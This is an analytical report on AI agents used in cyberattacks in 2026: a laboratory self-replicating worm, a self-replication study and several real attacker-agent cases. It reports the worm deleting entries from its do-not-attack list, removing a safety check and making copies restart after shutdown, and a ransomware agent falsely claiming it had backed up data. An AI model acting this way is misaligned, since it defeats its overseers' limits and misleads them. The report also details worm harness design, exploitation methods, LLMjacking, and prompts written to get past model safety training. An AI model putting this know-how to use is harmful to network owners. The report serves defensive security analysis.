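The NYU prototype attacked only the machine where someone had placed it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an agent that breaks into other machines and starts copies of itself there. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. In a week without human help, the agent copied itself to about 20 of them on average.

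The attacker in this scenario launches only the first agent. Agents launch all the later ones and pass their goal and tools on to them.

### One flaw or many

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, which take advantage of particular software flaws. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries in 2017, according to *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. A patch for the flaw it used had been available for months, and WannaCry could not use that flaw to infect machines that had the patch.

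An adaptive worm examines each machine, guesses at a weakness, tries an attack and uses the result to choose the next attempt. One copy might get in through outdated software and the next through a reused password, so no single patch stops both. But the method is slow. Each target takes hundreds of queries to the model, and the prototype needed about five days to reach half the network.

### How a small model managed it

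The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Earlier evaluations had rated such models too weak for this work. These models write faulty code, lose track of what they have found and repeat failed attempts.

Guan and colleagues compensated with an elaborate harness. It divides the attack into eight phases, from searching the network to starting a new copy, and gives the model only the information and tools for the current phase. It queries the model separately to propose a plan, check it against earlier failures, carry out a step and judge whether the step helped. If the model stops making progress, the harness makes it drop the idea and eventually the target. Ready-made tools do most of the copying, and a library supplies facts about known security flaws that a small model may lack.

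This design gives the model more freedom than the NYU team's orchestrator but less than an unconstrained agent would have. The phases run in a fixed order, but the model can choose which weakness to exploit and how, and it can return to a difficult machine later. That flexibility seems to make the fixed order workable even on an unfamiliar network.

The copies also share stolen passwords and avoid attacking the same machine at once. A copy on a camera or printer cannot run the model, so it sends its queries to a machine that can.

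### What happened in the fifteen runs

| Stage reached | Average number of machines per run | Share of all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 (±1.7) | 95% |
| Worm gained administrator access | 23.1 (±3.9) | 70% |
| Worm started a working copy | 20.4 (±3.2) | 62% |

The number of machines the worm entered varied more between runs than the number of weaknesses it found, judging by the ± figures, which are presumably standard deviations. The worm exploited 73.8% of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had identified, not 73.8% "of the network", as Guan and colleagues write. Copies reached an average of 5.1 generations from the first machine, and only two runs reached the maximum of seven.

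These counts are fairly trustworthy because the researchers inspected the machines directly for running agents and administrator access, rather than relying only on logs that a copy could alter.

Most failures came from poor execution. The worm correctly identified the weakness in 82% of attempts, but Guan and colleagues report that the break-in itself succeeded only 44% of the time. That figure probably excludes attempts that had already failed to identify the weakness, because their machine-by-machine results add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the model chose a suitable attack but carried it out incorrectly, for example with a syntax error or the wrong tool settings. In another quarter, it identified the type of flaw but could not locate it on the machine. These shares are approximate because a language model categorized the failures.

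Persistence made up for much of this. The worm compromised one web server in all 15 attempts, and two others once each, after 49 and 54 attempts. A human attacker would probably have given up on those two, but the worm's many copies could keep trying without extra human labour.

The conditions mostly favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran security software that could intervene, and every machine could reach every other. The researchers had also provided a login for at least two of the machines. But a set-up error made one machine impossible to enter in ten of the runs.

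### Whose computing power was it?

In the 15 main runs, all the worm's copies drew on a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs, although Guan and colleagues describe the worm as "powered by stolen compute". The pool stood in for machines the worm would have captured earlier. They used it because they had 30 GPUs and wanted to run the tests in parallel. When the worm took over one of the five machines designated as having a GPU, it started more copies but did not install a model there.

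They tested that step separately. The agent started with administrator credentials for the five machines. In 22 of 32 attempts, it installed the model and launched a copy that used it. It started an ordinary copy, with no model of its own, in 30 of the 32. The parts work separately, but no reported run combined them into a worm that broke into GPU machines and then spread using only what it had captured.

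*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Palisade Research, came closer to a self-sustaining system, though against easier targets. An agent hacked a server, copied the model's parameters onto it and started the model there as a new attacker. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model running on one GPU, succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts in which it did not refuse. In a longer demonstration, it started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

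Each of those targets had a suitable GPU, one simple flaw and a stored login that gave direct access to the operating system. The agent also received the target's address. Guan and colleagues' worm had to find its own targets but ran on computing power the researchers supplied. Air and colleagues gave their agents the targets, but the agents installed their own model.

With a larger Qwen model, the success rate also fell along the chain of copies, from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, excluding refusals. An outbreak grows only if each copy produces more than one further copy on average. At rates of 9% and 6%, a copy would need about 11 and 17 attempts, respectively, to produce one successor.

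Newer models are likely to do better. One small Qwen model never completed the copying in 25 attempts, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 4 of 31. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. (The commercial models copied a Qwen model, because they had no access to their own parameters.)

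### What an infection costs the attacker

Attackers have traditionally had to choose between tailoring their attacks and reaching many victims. Tailoring a break-in to one company takes expensive expert work, so attackers reserve it for valuable targets. A conventional worm can cheaply reach thousands of machines, but only those with the flaw it exploits. Guan and colleagues argue that an adaptive worm removes this choice because it tailors each attack without human labour and does its computing on victims' machines, so its "marginal cost per new infection is zero". Small organisations that were never worth an expert's time could then become targets.

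Stealing computing power saves an attacker little at first. Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100, one of the two GPU types in the worm tests, at $1 to $2 an hour. Each main run used two GPUs on average, which would cost roughly $340 to $670 for a week, or $16 to $33 for each infected machine. A criminal could easily afford that for one company's network. At that rate, an outbreak the size of WannaCry would cost about $5 million to $10 million, and stealing the computing power would matter much more.

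Even for a small attack, stolen hardware has another advantage, which is that no provider can cut off the attacker's access. A company that rents out GPUs can end the rental, and a model provider can close an account, but neither can stop an open-weight model running on a victim's server. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept the worm from using any keys to commercial models that it found, which would have been a form of LLMjacking. Such keys would have given it access to stronger models, but the providers could have cut it off.

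The model's refusals are still an obstacle, but a weak one. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of Air and colleagues' 124 initial attempts, but it did so inconsistently, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

Zero marginal cost also excludes the cost of building the worm. Guan and colleagues attribute its success largely to the harness, which took a team of specialists to develop. But once one group has built such a harness, others could steal or buy it.

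### Hardware, patches and defended networks

The need for a large GPU is the main physical limit on the worm's spread. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* says the model runs on "normal computers", which is misleading because suitable data-centre GPUs reportedly sell for $25,000 to $40,000 each. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs have shipped in four years, most of them large enough, but that figure doesn't show how many a worm could reach and break into. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

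One GPU can serve many copies of the worm, so it does not need one on every machine. The hardware requirement is also falling. Air and colleagues calculate that their smaller models should fit on a high-end consumer card, though they did not test this. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers warned that small models could copy themselves onto smart TVs and appliances (CBS News, *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, 2026). Landymore wrote in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (2026) that this might be only months away. If so, the shortage of suitable hardware will not protect networks for long.

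Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto project, went further than the experiment supports when he told the New York Times that "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this". The worm used no undiscovered flaws, and in an average run it failed to copy itself to more than 12 of the 33 machines, although nearly all of them were vulnerable. Each patch closes one route, though not all of them. In University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* (2026), Papernot urges people to install updates, use strong passwords and turn on multifactor authentication. The last two matter because a software patch cannot fix a reused password.

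Patching would help less if worms could exploit new flaws before organisations fixed them. Guan and colleagues set up three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using published information about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. But the network was isolated, so the researchers must have supplied that information. A worm in the wild would have to find it or receive it from its author, and defenders could look for the channel an author used to send regular updates.

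Dividing a network into separate segments would leave each copy of the worm fewer machines to attack, and it could cut off copies that rely on a GPU elsewhere. Guan and colleagues say on their project page that "even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach", but they did not test this.

The largest unknown is how the worm would fare against people trying to stop it. The prototype did nothing to conceal its activity. It connected to unusual ports, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same stolen passwords across the network. Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University told Live Science that even basic monitoring could flag some of its behaviour, and called the work "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, told the New York Times that AI systems "do weird stuff, and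 that can trigger security defences".

Guan and colleagues reply that they left out concealment on purpose and that a criminal would include it. This is a fair reason not to assume that later worms will be as easy to detect as the prototype. But it doesn't answer Lahav, because a model that fails at most of its attacks leaves evidence of those failures whether or not it tries to hide.

### Keeping the worm in the laboratory

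All 33 machines were virtual machines, which software called a hypervisor simulated on the laboratory's servers. The researchers enforced containment from outside the virtual machines because an agent with administrator rights on a machine can disable any protection installed there.

The hypervisor blocked all traffic that the researchers had not allowed. A separate server answered download requests from a stored collection, so the machines appeared to have internet access. Another rule stopped the laboratory's servers from contacting the internet. The agent also needed a permit from the hypervisor to start, mainly so that nobody would launch it by accident on an ordinary computer.

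The worm justified this caution by taking actions nobody had asked for. The researchers had given it a list of addresses it must not attack, and several times it removed an address so that it could attack that machine. It also edited out a faulty safety check that had stopped new copies from starting on some systems. In two runs, it arranged for its copies to restart if someone shut them down. The outer controls held throughout, although a later review found a minor gap in the firewall rules.

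Guan and colleagues also limited what they published. They left out the model's name, much of the harness and the details of its tools. They have not released the code, but plan to let vetted researchers apply for access. They consulted their university and informed the Canadian government.

Withholding the harness makes the work harder to check, because outsiders cannot test whether the results depended on it. Air and colleagues, by contrast, published the code for their experiments. Without a shared standard for what to publish, the team that publishes more largely determines how much attackers can learn.

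### Calling it back

Most of the agents in the earlier cases could have been stopped remotely. Amazon could have blocked the identical request arriving from its customers, and a firewall could have cut off the NYU prototype from its model. Once copies run their own model on hijacked machines, nobody can stop all of them remotely. The model's publisher can withdraw the download, but that doesn't affect copies that already have the file.

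The worm's author could build in a stop command, but could not be sure it would work. Copies that edit their own code might remove the command, and others might be on machines it never reaches. MITRE's remark that deploying an agent means a loss of control for the attacker applies especially here. An attacker who meant to hit one company could not reliably stop the worm if it spread to a hospital.

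An accident in Toronto showed that even a small clean-up can be hard. The researchers had mistakenly packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread rapidly. After 80 hours they shut down its processes by hand but missed one, even though they had built the 33-machine network themselves and had complete access to it. The remaining agent still had the passwords and set off a second wave. The researchers left this run out of their main results.

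If defenders disabled every machine that ran the model, the worm's other copies could no longer reason. Guan and colleagues' claim that disabling "any subset of compromised hosts" would not neutralise the worm therefore cannot be literally true. Air and colleagues make the weaker claim that for agents which spread this way "there is no single off switch". In the main runs, however, every query passed back through the first infected machine to reach the GPU pool, so cutting off that machine should have stopped all the copies. A worm in the wild might have many GPU machines, but it would still be sensible for defenders to find those first.

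The maker may therefore be unable to recall the worm even where a clean-up is possible. Each organisation can isolate its own machines, change the stolen passwords and close the routes the worm used, but machines whose owners do nothing could reinfect the rest.

Defenders would not have to find every copy at once, either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of infection spreading between two groups. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, but because each also infects the other, every generation is about 1.09 times the size of the last. Isolation and limits on persistence reduce that factor to 0.38, so a hundred infections would lead to about 38 in the next generation and 15 in the one after. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for an adaptive worm on a defended network.

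## Four attackers' agents found in 2026: where they ran and whose models they used

The agents in the Nx attack only listed files, and the Toronto worm ran only in a laboratory. Between July and November 2026, four security teams reported agents that real attackers had built for more ambitious work, including break-ins, theft and extortion. All four teams described in some detail what the agents did or could do. They were less clear about where the agent program ran, so it is hard to tell whether an attacker deployed the agent inside the victim's systems or used it to attack them from outside.

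### JADEPUFFER: ransomware that may have lost its own key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an AI agent that broke into one server, used it to reach another and held the second server's data to ransom. Sysdig, the cloud security company where Clark directs threat research, published the account on 1 July. In May, Sysdig had documented another attacker's agent, which used a single flaw in the notebook program Marimo to reach an internal database.

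JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator. The intrusion began on a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, where a known flaw let outsiders run code without logging in. The agent searched the server for cryptocurrency wallets, database passwords and keys to AI services and cloud accounts. It copied Langflow's own database, looked for other services on the internal network and opened a file store that still had its default password. It also left a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

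The main target was a separate production server with a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other programs. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password, but Sysdig does not know where the password came from. The agent gave itself an administrator account in Nacos, encrypted all 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a demand for payment in Bitcoin. It then deleted entire databases.

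The extortion was badly done. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and did not save it or send it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the data even by paying. That may be slightly too strong, because the agent was evidently reading the output of its commands, so the attacker's own logs could still contain the key.

The payment address is also doubtful. It appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, but it also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark cannot tell whether the model reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator controls the wallet. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up the victim's data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. A person reviewing the agent's work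 might have caught these problems before the data was gone.

Sysdig has good evidence that a model wrote the commands. Clark counted more than 600 separate pieces of code, full of comments explaining why the agent had taken each step. When a login to the new Nacos account failed, a working 15-line fix followed 31 seconds later. A person using a chatbot might manage that once, but probably not repeatedly through a long session. Clark adds that the agent read text planted on a target and acted on it in a way that an ordinary scanner could not have. Outsiders can't judge this claim because Clark doesn't describe the text or the action.

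The evidence that the agent ran unsupervised is weaker. Somebody started it, and that person may have chosen the target and supplied the unexplained password. Sysdig never saw the system prompt or the agent's configuration. An operator could have watched the whole session without leaving a trace in the code.

Clark also does not say where the agent ran. It very probably ran outside the victim's systems, perhaps on a machine the attacker rented, and sent its commands in. All the code reached the Langflow server from outside, one piece at a time, through the same flaw, and an agent running on that server would not have needed to break in again for every step. The scheduled task the agent left behind was a fixed command, not an agent. Nobody outside the operation knows which model the agent used or who paid for it.

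The Langflow server was probably a decoy. Clark mentions the planted text and a file captured inside a "jail", and a decoy would explain why Sysdig has such a full record of the commands. If so, the production server was the only real victim, and Sysdig saw that part of the attack from the traffic passing through its decoy, without the victim's own records.

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), a follow-up published on 20 July, describes the operator's return to the same Langflow server with a ransomware program called ENCFORGE. The program targets roughly 180 file types, many of them used to store trained AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. The agent had written its own encryption code in the first attack, but this time the attacker supplied ENCFORGE ready-made and left the agent to find a way to deliver it. When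 the preferred route failed, the agent found a way out of the container running Langflow.

ENCFORGE ran with a label that Sysdig took as a sign that the operator was tracking this server as one of several targets, The Hacker News (2026) reports. But Sysdig disclosed no other victims. WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* notes that most of what is known about JADEPUFFER comes from Sysdig's research. WatchGuard describes the agent as deploying ransomware "across the network", a broader claim than Clark's account of one encrypted configuration store.

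### A company breached in under ten hours

In September, Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported an intrusion that combined a human attacker with several agents. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes the intrusion as part of a ransomware attack on an unnamed company.

The attacker got in through a publicly reachable interface and set an agent to map the company's internal services. Other agents searched the company's source code for passwords and access tokens that developers had left there. The attacker used these to enter the system that stored the company's most important secrets, and took administrator credentials from it. The attacker then misused the company's automated build system to obtain keys to its cloud accounts, including its AI services. These steps took less than ten hours and involved more than 50 techniques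 from ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attack methods. Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally need about two weeks.

A person stayed in charge throughout. Unit 42 writes that "The actor sets objectives and makes consequential decisions", while the agents carried out the work, shared results and adjusted their plans. Unit 42 also writes that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but that word describes the individual steps better than the whole operation.

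In one failed attempt, the attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems. A rule blocked unapproved changes to those files, and would have done so regardless of the attacker's speed.

Unit 42 investigated the breach, so it presumably had much better access to the victim's records than Sysdig did in the JADEPUFFER case. But its published account is short, with no logs and few details outsiders could check. It omits whether the attacker encrypted anything and whether the company paid. Some of the evidence for AI comes from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations about using frontier models (the most capable ones available). Someone demanding money has an obvious reason to seem formidable, which may also be why the attacker had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's security failings and left it behind.

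Unit 42 did find support of its own, including parallel calls to several models, scripts that a model had very probably written, and text files in which agents left notes for one another. It does not say whose machines those files were on, although that would help establish where the agents ran. The attacker had tunnelled into the network, so the agents could have run on the company's machines or worked through the tunnel from a server elsewhere. Unit 42's table of techniques does not include "Deploy AI Agent", but the table is only a selection.

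Unit 42 reports that the attacker first used frontier models through accounts it does not identify. After stealing the cloud keys, the attacker also used the victim company's own AI services to support the rest of the attack.

### The agent that sent its instructions to a honeypot

Symantec researchers put a honeypot online, a fake system meant to attract attackers and record what they do. It imitated an unprotected AI service, and in the summer of 2026 an attacker's agent tried to use the fake service as its model. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) summarises the findings, which Symantec published on 21 October.

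An agent program sends its instructions and tool list with its first query. The attacker directed that query to a service that belonged to Symantec, so Symantec received the agent's full instructions.

The instructions gave the agent about 74 tools for scanning the internet for targets, breaking into common web software, stealing databases and passwords, and managing networks of infected machines. The operators wanted to mine cryptocurrency on the machines they captured and to reinfect any that they lost. They also seem to have expected refusals, since they wrote the instructions to get around the safety training of commercial models, partly by presenting credential theft as ordinary development work.

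The agent's instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. This is a limit, not the number of actions it took. At ten seconds per action, reaching it would take more than eleven days of continuous work. By setting the limit that high, the operators effectively chose to let the agent run unattended, although they might still have checked on it occasionally.

The honeypot did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec learned what the agent could attempt but not how well it worked. Poireault reports no confirmed victim of the agent's tools, although the headline of Markovic (2026), *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes attacks under way. A separate request to the honeypot contained a script for installing and hiding mining software, which shows that somebody was trying to infect machines. The honeypot received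 more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but not all of them came from this agent.

Symantec's researchers called the model "a reasoning engine that plans and drives the attack", while the tool's own modules scan, break in and mine on other people's machines. One attack could therefore involve three parties: the operator running the agent program, the owner of the exposed model and the target. The program was not on the honeypot, which only received its requests. It is unclear from Poireault's account whether the program ran on the operator's own server or on a machine the operator had already captured.

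### exploit_agent: from a published fix to an attack

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a system it calls "exploit_agent", which looks for weaknesses by studying security fixes. When a software maker repairs a flaw, anyone can often find it by comparing the old and new code. Attackers have long used this method to break into systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix.

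exploit_agent automates the whole process. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, it continuously compares versions of widely used software from before and after a fix. It then works out what the change reveals, writes an attack and launches it without asking anyone. Investigators also found scripts for exploring a compromised network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server. One script removed webshells that rival attackers had left.

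Google attributes the operation to Russian speakers because the code contains Russian comments, including in a configuration file with instructions on where to enter keys for AI services. This is modest evidence, since anyone can write such comments or copy code that contains them. Google did not name a group or a government. Data on the server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

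The agent's location is clearer here than in the other cases. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that Google found the Russian comments in an installation on one server. Otto calls it a staging server, a machine from which attackers prepare and launch attacks. The agent attacked other organisations' websites from there. Neither article says whether the attackers rented the server or had taken it over.

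The system used several models, some from outside AI companies and some that the attackers could host themselves. The configuration file shows that someone had to supply keys for the outside services, but not whether those keys were bought or stolen. The models they could host themselves would give the attackers a fallback if an AI company closed their accounts.

It is unclear how often exploit_agent succeeded. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attackers had used models to find flaws, write the attack code and gain "unauthorised access to organisations". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious, saying the system was set up to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in". Neither article gives a number of victims or a success rate.

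After the makers of the PHP programming language fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Google judged that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Otto also notes that Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that attackers exploited in August, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. That rise is little evidence about exploit_agent, because exploit_agent starts from flaws that a software maker has already fixed.

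### What LLMjacking gives an attacker

The agent in Symantec's case searched for models to use without permission, and the attacker in Unit 42's case took over the victim's models. Both are examples of LLMjacking. Attackers can do this by stealing a key to a commercial service, using AI services in a cloud account they have already breached, or finding a model that its owner has put online without a login.

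The last route, using a model that someone else has left exposed, may be the easiest. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. On 12 June 2026, it observed an attacker using an exposed model to drive an automated hacking tool. Petri's *Attackers Exploit Exposed Enterprise AI Infrastructure to Power Autonomous Agents* reports that researchers at the security company Zenity found attackers doing the same with companies' AI systems. The attacker configures an agent to use the exposed system as its model provider and does not need to breach the company's network.

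The most obvious benefit of LLMjacking is that somebody else pays for the computing, which could be very expensive for an agent allowed 100,000 actions. Clark argues that an attacker who runs an agent this way has costs "close to zero", though that leaves out the work of building the agent and finding models for it.

LLMjacking also gives attackers some anonymity. An AI company that notices malicious requests made with a stolen key will see the key's owner, not the attacker. It can cancel the key, but the attacker loses nothing of their own and can switch to another. With a self-hosted model, there may be no AI company watching the requests. The model's owner can still record the address the requests came from, but that may lead only to another hijacked machine.

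The third benefit is that the agents' traffic looks normal. Unit 42 points out that an attacker who uses a company's own AI services can hide the agents' requests among those the company expects. This helps only if the company already uses the same services heavily and the requests come from accounts that normally use them. An attacker who reaches an exposed server from an unfamiliar address still gets free computing, but the requests are harder to hide.

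These benefits come with some loss of control. The attacker has to accept whatever model the owner has installed, which may be too weak for the task, and the owner can switch it off at any time. Commercial models may also refuse the attacker's requests. Worse, whoever runs the model can read everything the agent sends it, as Symantec's honeypot showed. An attacker with a paid account takes a similar risk with the AI company, but at least knows who that company is.

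### Agents outside the victim's systems and agents inside

Security companies often write that attackers "deployed" an agent without meaning that it ran on the victim's machines. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), for example, describes campaigns in which attackers "deployed autonomous AI agents" to automate intrusions. The ATLAS technique covers only agents that the attacker launches in the victim's environment. The table applies that test to the four cases and adds another of Google's cases for contrast.

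| Case | Where the agent program ran | Whose model it used | What people did | In the victim's environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADEPUFFER | Not reported, very probably outside | Unknown | Started it, otherwise unknown | Probably not |
| Unit 42's ten-hour intrusion | Not reported | Frontier models, later also the victim's AI services | Set goals and made the main decisions | Possibly |
| Symantec's honeypot agent | Not reported, but not on the honeypot | Other people's exposed models | Wrote the goal and set a limit of 100,000 actions | Not shown |
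| exploit_agent | Staging server | Outside services and self-hosted models | Set it up, with no approval needed for attacks | No, unless the server was itself hijacked |
| Credential theft campaign, second quarter of 2026 | A breached organisation's cloud | An AI coding chatbot, account not reported | Wrote a prompt and supplied agent instructions | Apparently yes |

Only the last case seems to fit the definition. According to ITPro, a financially motivated attacker compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure and deployed cooperating agents there. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and ran a mass campaign to steal passwords and keys. CyberInsider places the intrusion in the second quarter of 2026. The organisation was a victim, but the attacker also used its cloud as a base for the wider campaign.

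An agent on a hijacked server complicates the definition because it may be inside one victim's systems while it attacks many others from outside. If exploit_agent's staging server belonged to an unwitting company, that company could say an attacker had deployed an agent in its systems, though the owners of the French websites could not.

Many attackers have little reason to run the agent inside the victim's systems. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Cisco's Talos security team collected from attackers' own machines, where the attackers ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes 66 AI-driven operations that one operator ran from a single server over sixteen days, reaching 48 systems. An attacker can run that many operations from one place without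 installing an agent on every target. If a victim cleans up its machines, the agent loses access to them but keeps running, with its notes intact. The victim's firewall also cannot cut the agent off from its model, whereas it could cut off the NYU prototype.

The operator also keeps more control over an agent that runs outside the victim's systems, and can stop it or change its goal after noticing a mistake. The Amazon Q attacker had no way to do this. JADEPUFFER's operator presumably could have, but either was not watching or did not object.

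Running the agent outside the victim's network has two main drawbacks for the attacker. Every command has to cross into that network, so closing the connection ends the attack on that victim. A central server also holds evidence of every operation run from it. VULONE learned about its operator's campaign because the server was exposed to the internet, and Google studied exploit_agent through an installation on a server.

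An agent inside the victim's systems avoids some of this traffic and can keep working without a connection to its operator, as long as it can still reach a model. It may be able to use the victim's AI subscription, as in the Nx attack. But it is limited by the victim's account permissions and firewall, and it may leave its instructions and notes on a machine that investigators can examine.

To a defender, an agent running outside the victim's systems looks much like a skilled and very fast human intruder. The usual barriers still apply, such as patches, strong passwords and limits on what each account can do. Blocking agent programs on company machines could have stopped the Nx agents but not exploit_agent.

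### Several claims to be first

Sysdig and Google each announced a first in 2026, and Anthropic had done so the year before. The three claims concern different things:

- **Anthropic, November 2025.** Schneier, in *AI as Cyberattacker*, quotes the company's claim to have documented the first "large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention". The word "substantial" matters, because Anthropic's account still allows for occasional human input.
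- **Sysdig, July 2026.** Clark calls JADEPUFFER the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", in which a model drove a complete extortion operation from beginning to end.
- **Google, November 2026.** Otto reports Google's belief that exploit_agent carried out the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage.

Otto's version conflicts with Sysdig's. If a model ran the whole JADEPUFFER operation in the summer, an attack in November was not the first of its kind. Vanderlee made a narrower claim that removes most of the conflict, calling exploit_agent the first example "that we identified" in which attackers had automated finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and using that code to break in. JADEPUFFER's agent relied on flaws that others had already published, so Google's narrower claim is plausible. It does not cover who first automated the rest of an attack.

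None of the companies can rule out human involvement. They can see that commands arrived quickly, that later commands fixed earlier errors, and that the commands contained comments typical of a model. They usually can't see whether a person chose the target, read the results or restarted a stuck agent. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes a September 2026 intrusion in which attackers first typed commands by hand, with spelling mistakes, and security software stopped every program they tried to install. The next day, long, error-free scripts arrived for almost two hours. People were plainly behind the attack, but a defender who saw only the second day might have described it as autonomous.

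A company that discovers a "first" also gains publicity for products that defend against it. Sysdig sells tools that detect attacks on running cloud systems, and Clark recommends that kind of detection. Unit 42 ends its report by promoting its "Frontier AI Defense" service. Symantec and Google also sell security products. These commercial interests don't mean that the companies invented anything, and few others can observe such attacks. But no named victim has confirmed any of the four cases, and outsiders have little evidence for checking how independently the agents operated.

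The companies' less flattering details are easier to trust because they make the threat look smaller. Sysdig admits that it cannot explain the Bitcoin address, Unit 42 admits that a person made the important decisions, and Symantec admits that its honeypot never ran the agent's tools. Symantec also found that none of the agent's individual techniques were new, and Clark makes the same point about JADEPUFFER. The change was that one operator could hand more of those techniques to a model at once. Symantec has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, most of them in September, so how common such attacks have become may soon matter much more than who was first.

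## What happens when nobody watches the agent: the Hermes campaign reported in July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42 published details from the log of an attacker's AI agent. The researchers recovered no instruction from the operator after the first. The agent gave up on one kind of target and chose another on its own, but it did not break into any systems. It also exposed its operator's working files to the internet, which is how Unit 42 obtained the log.

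Investigators could read the agent's own notes in the Hermes campaign, whereas with JADEPUFFER they had to infer from the commands they captured how much a person was involved. The campaign helps show what an attacker gives up by leaving an agent unattended. However, the agent ran on the attacker's side and reached its targets over the internet, so the campaign falls outside MITRE's definition of "Deploy AI Agent" and cannot show what happens when an agent runs inside a victim's systems.

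### One instruction and two failed attacks

The operator used the names knaithe and KnYuan. Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, in southern China, and describes them as an opportunist. They already ran a service that collected reports of serious software flaws from 17 sources, used a DeepSeek model to pick out the exploitable ones, and sent alerts through Telegram.

For attacks, they connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness from Nous Research, and sent it instructions through Telegram. They also gave it a procedure for searching FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. The session that Unit 42 recovered took place on 7 May:

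1. **Langflow.** The agent began with a recent flaw in Langflow, the program through which JADEPUFFER had entered its first server. It downloaded a public exploit and found 84 Langflow servers, but the attack needed settings that the one apparently vulnerable server did not have. The agent noted "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0" and moved on.
2. **A new target.** It compared how widely people used ten families of software and ranked public exploits from 2026 by their stars on GitHub, which users award to projects they like. It settled on n8n, a program for automating office workflows. FOFA listed 647,017 copies worldwide, 25,209 of them in China.
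3. **n8n.** The agent sampled about 100 Chinese addresses, contacted roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. One had web forms, but they required a login. The agent looked at the exploit again and noticed that it needed a form anyone could use to upload a file. It scanned more than 50 other servers and found no such form. The recovered log ends there.

The agent was sensible to drop Langflow but less careful in choosing n8n. It took the exploit's GitHub stars as a sign that attackers were using it widely, but stars show only interest, and many of the interested people are defenders. The agent also searched for targets before properly checking what the exploit required, although it already had the code.

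Unit 42 writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". That estimate seems far too high for a session in which the agent ran some searches, compared ten products and checked the versions of about 40 servers. An ordinary script could check the versions just as fast. The agent probably saved its operator the work of reading about each flaw and deciding what to try next, which might take a person an afternoon.

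Unit 42 also concludes that "the margin of failure was narrow", because only ordinary settings stopped both attacks. The log is too short to show whether this is right. If one server in fifty had met all the conditions for the n8n attack, a scan of 50 servers would still have found none about 36% of the time, and China alone would have had about 500 such servers. But the log is also consistent with almost no servers meeting the conditions.

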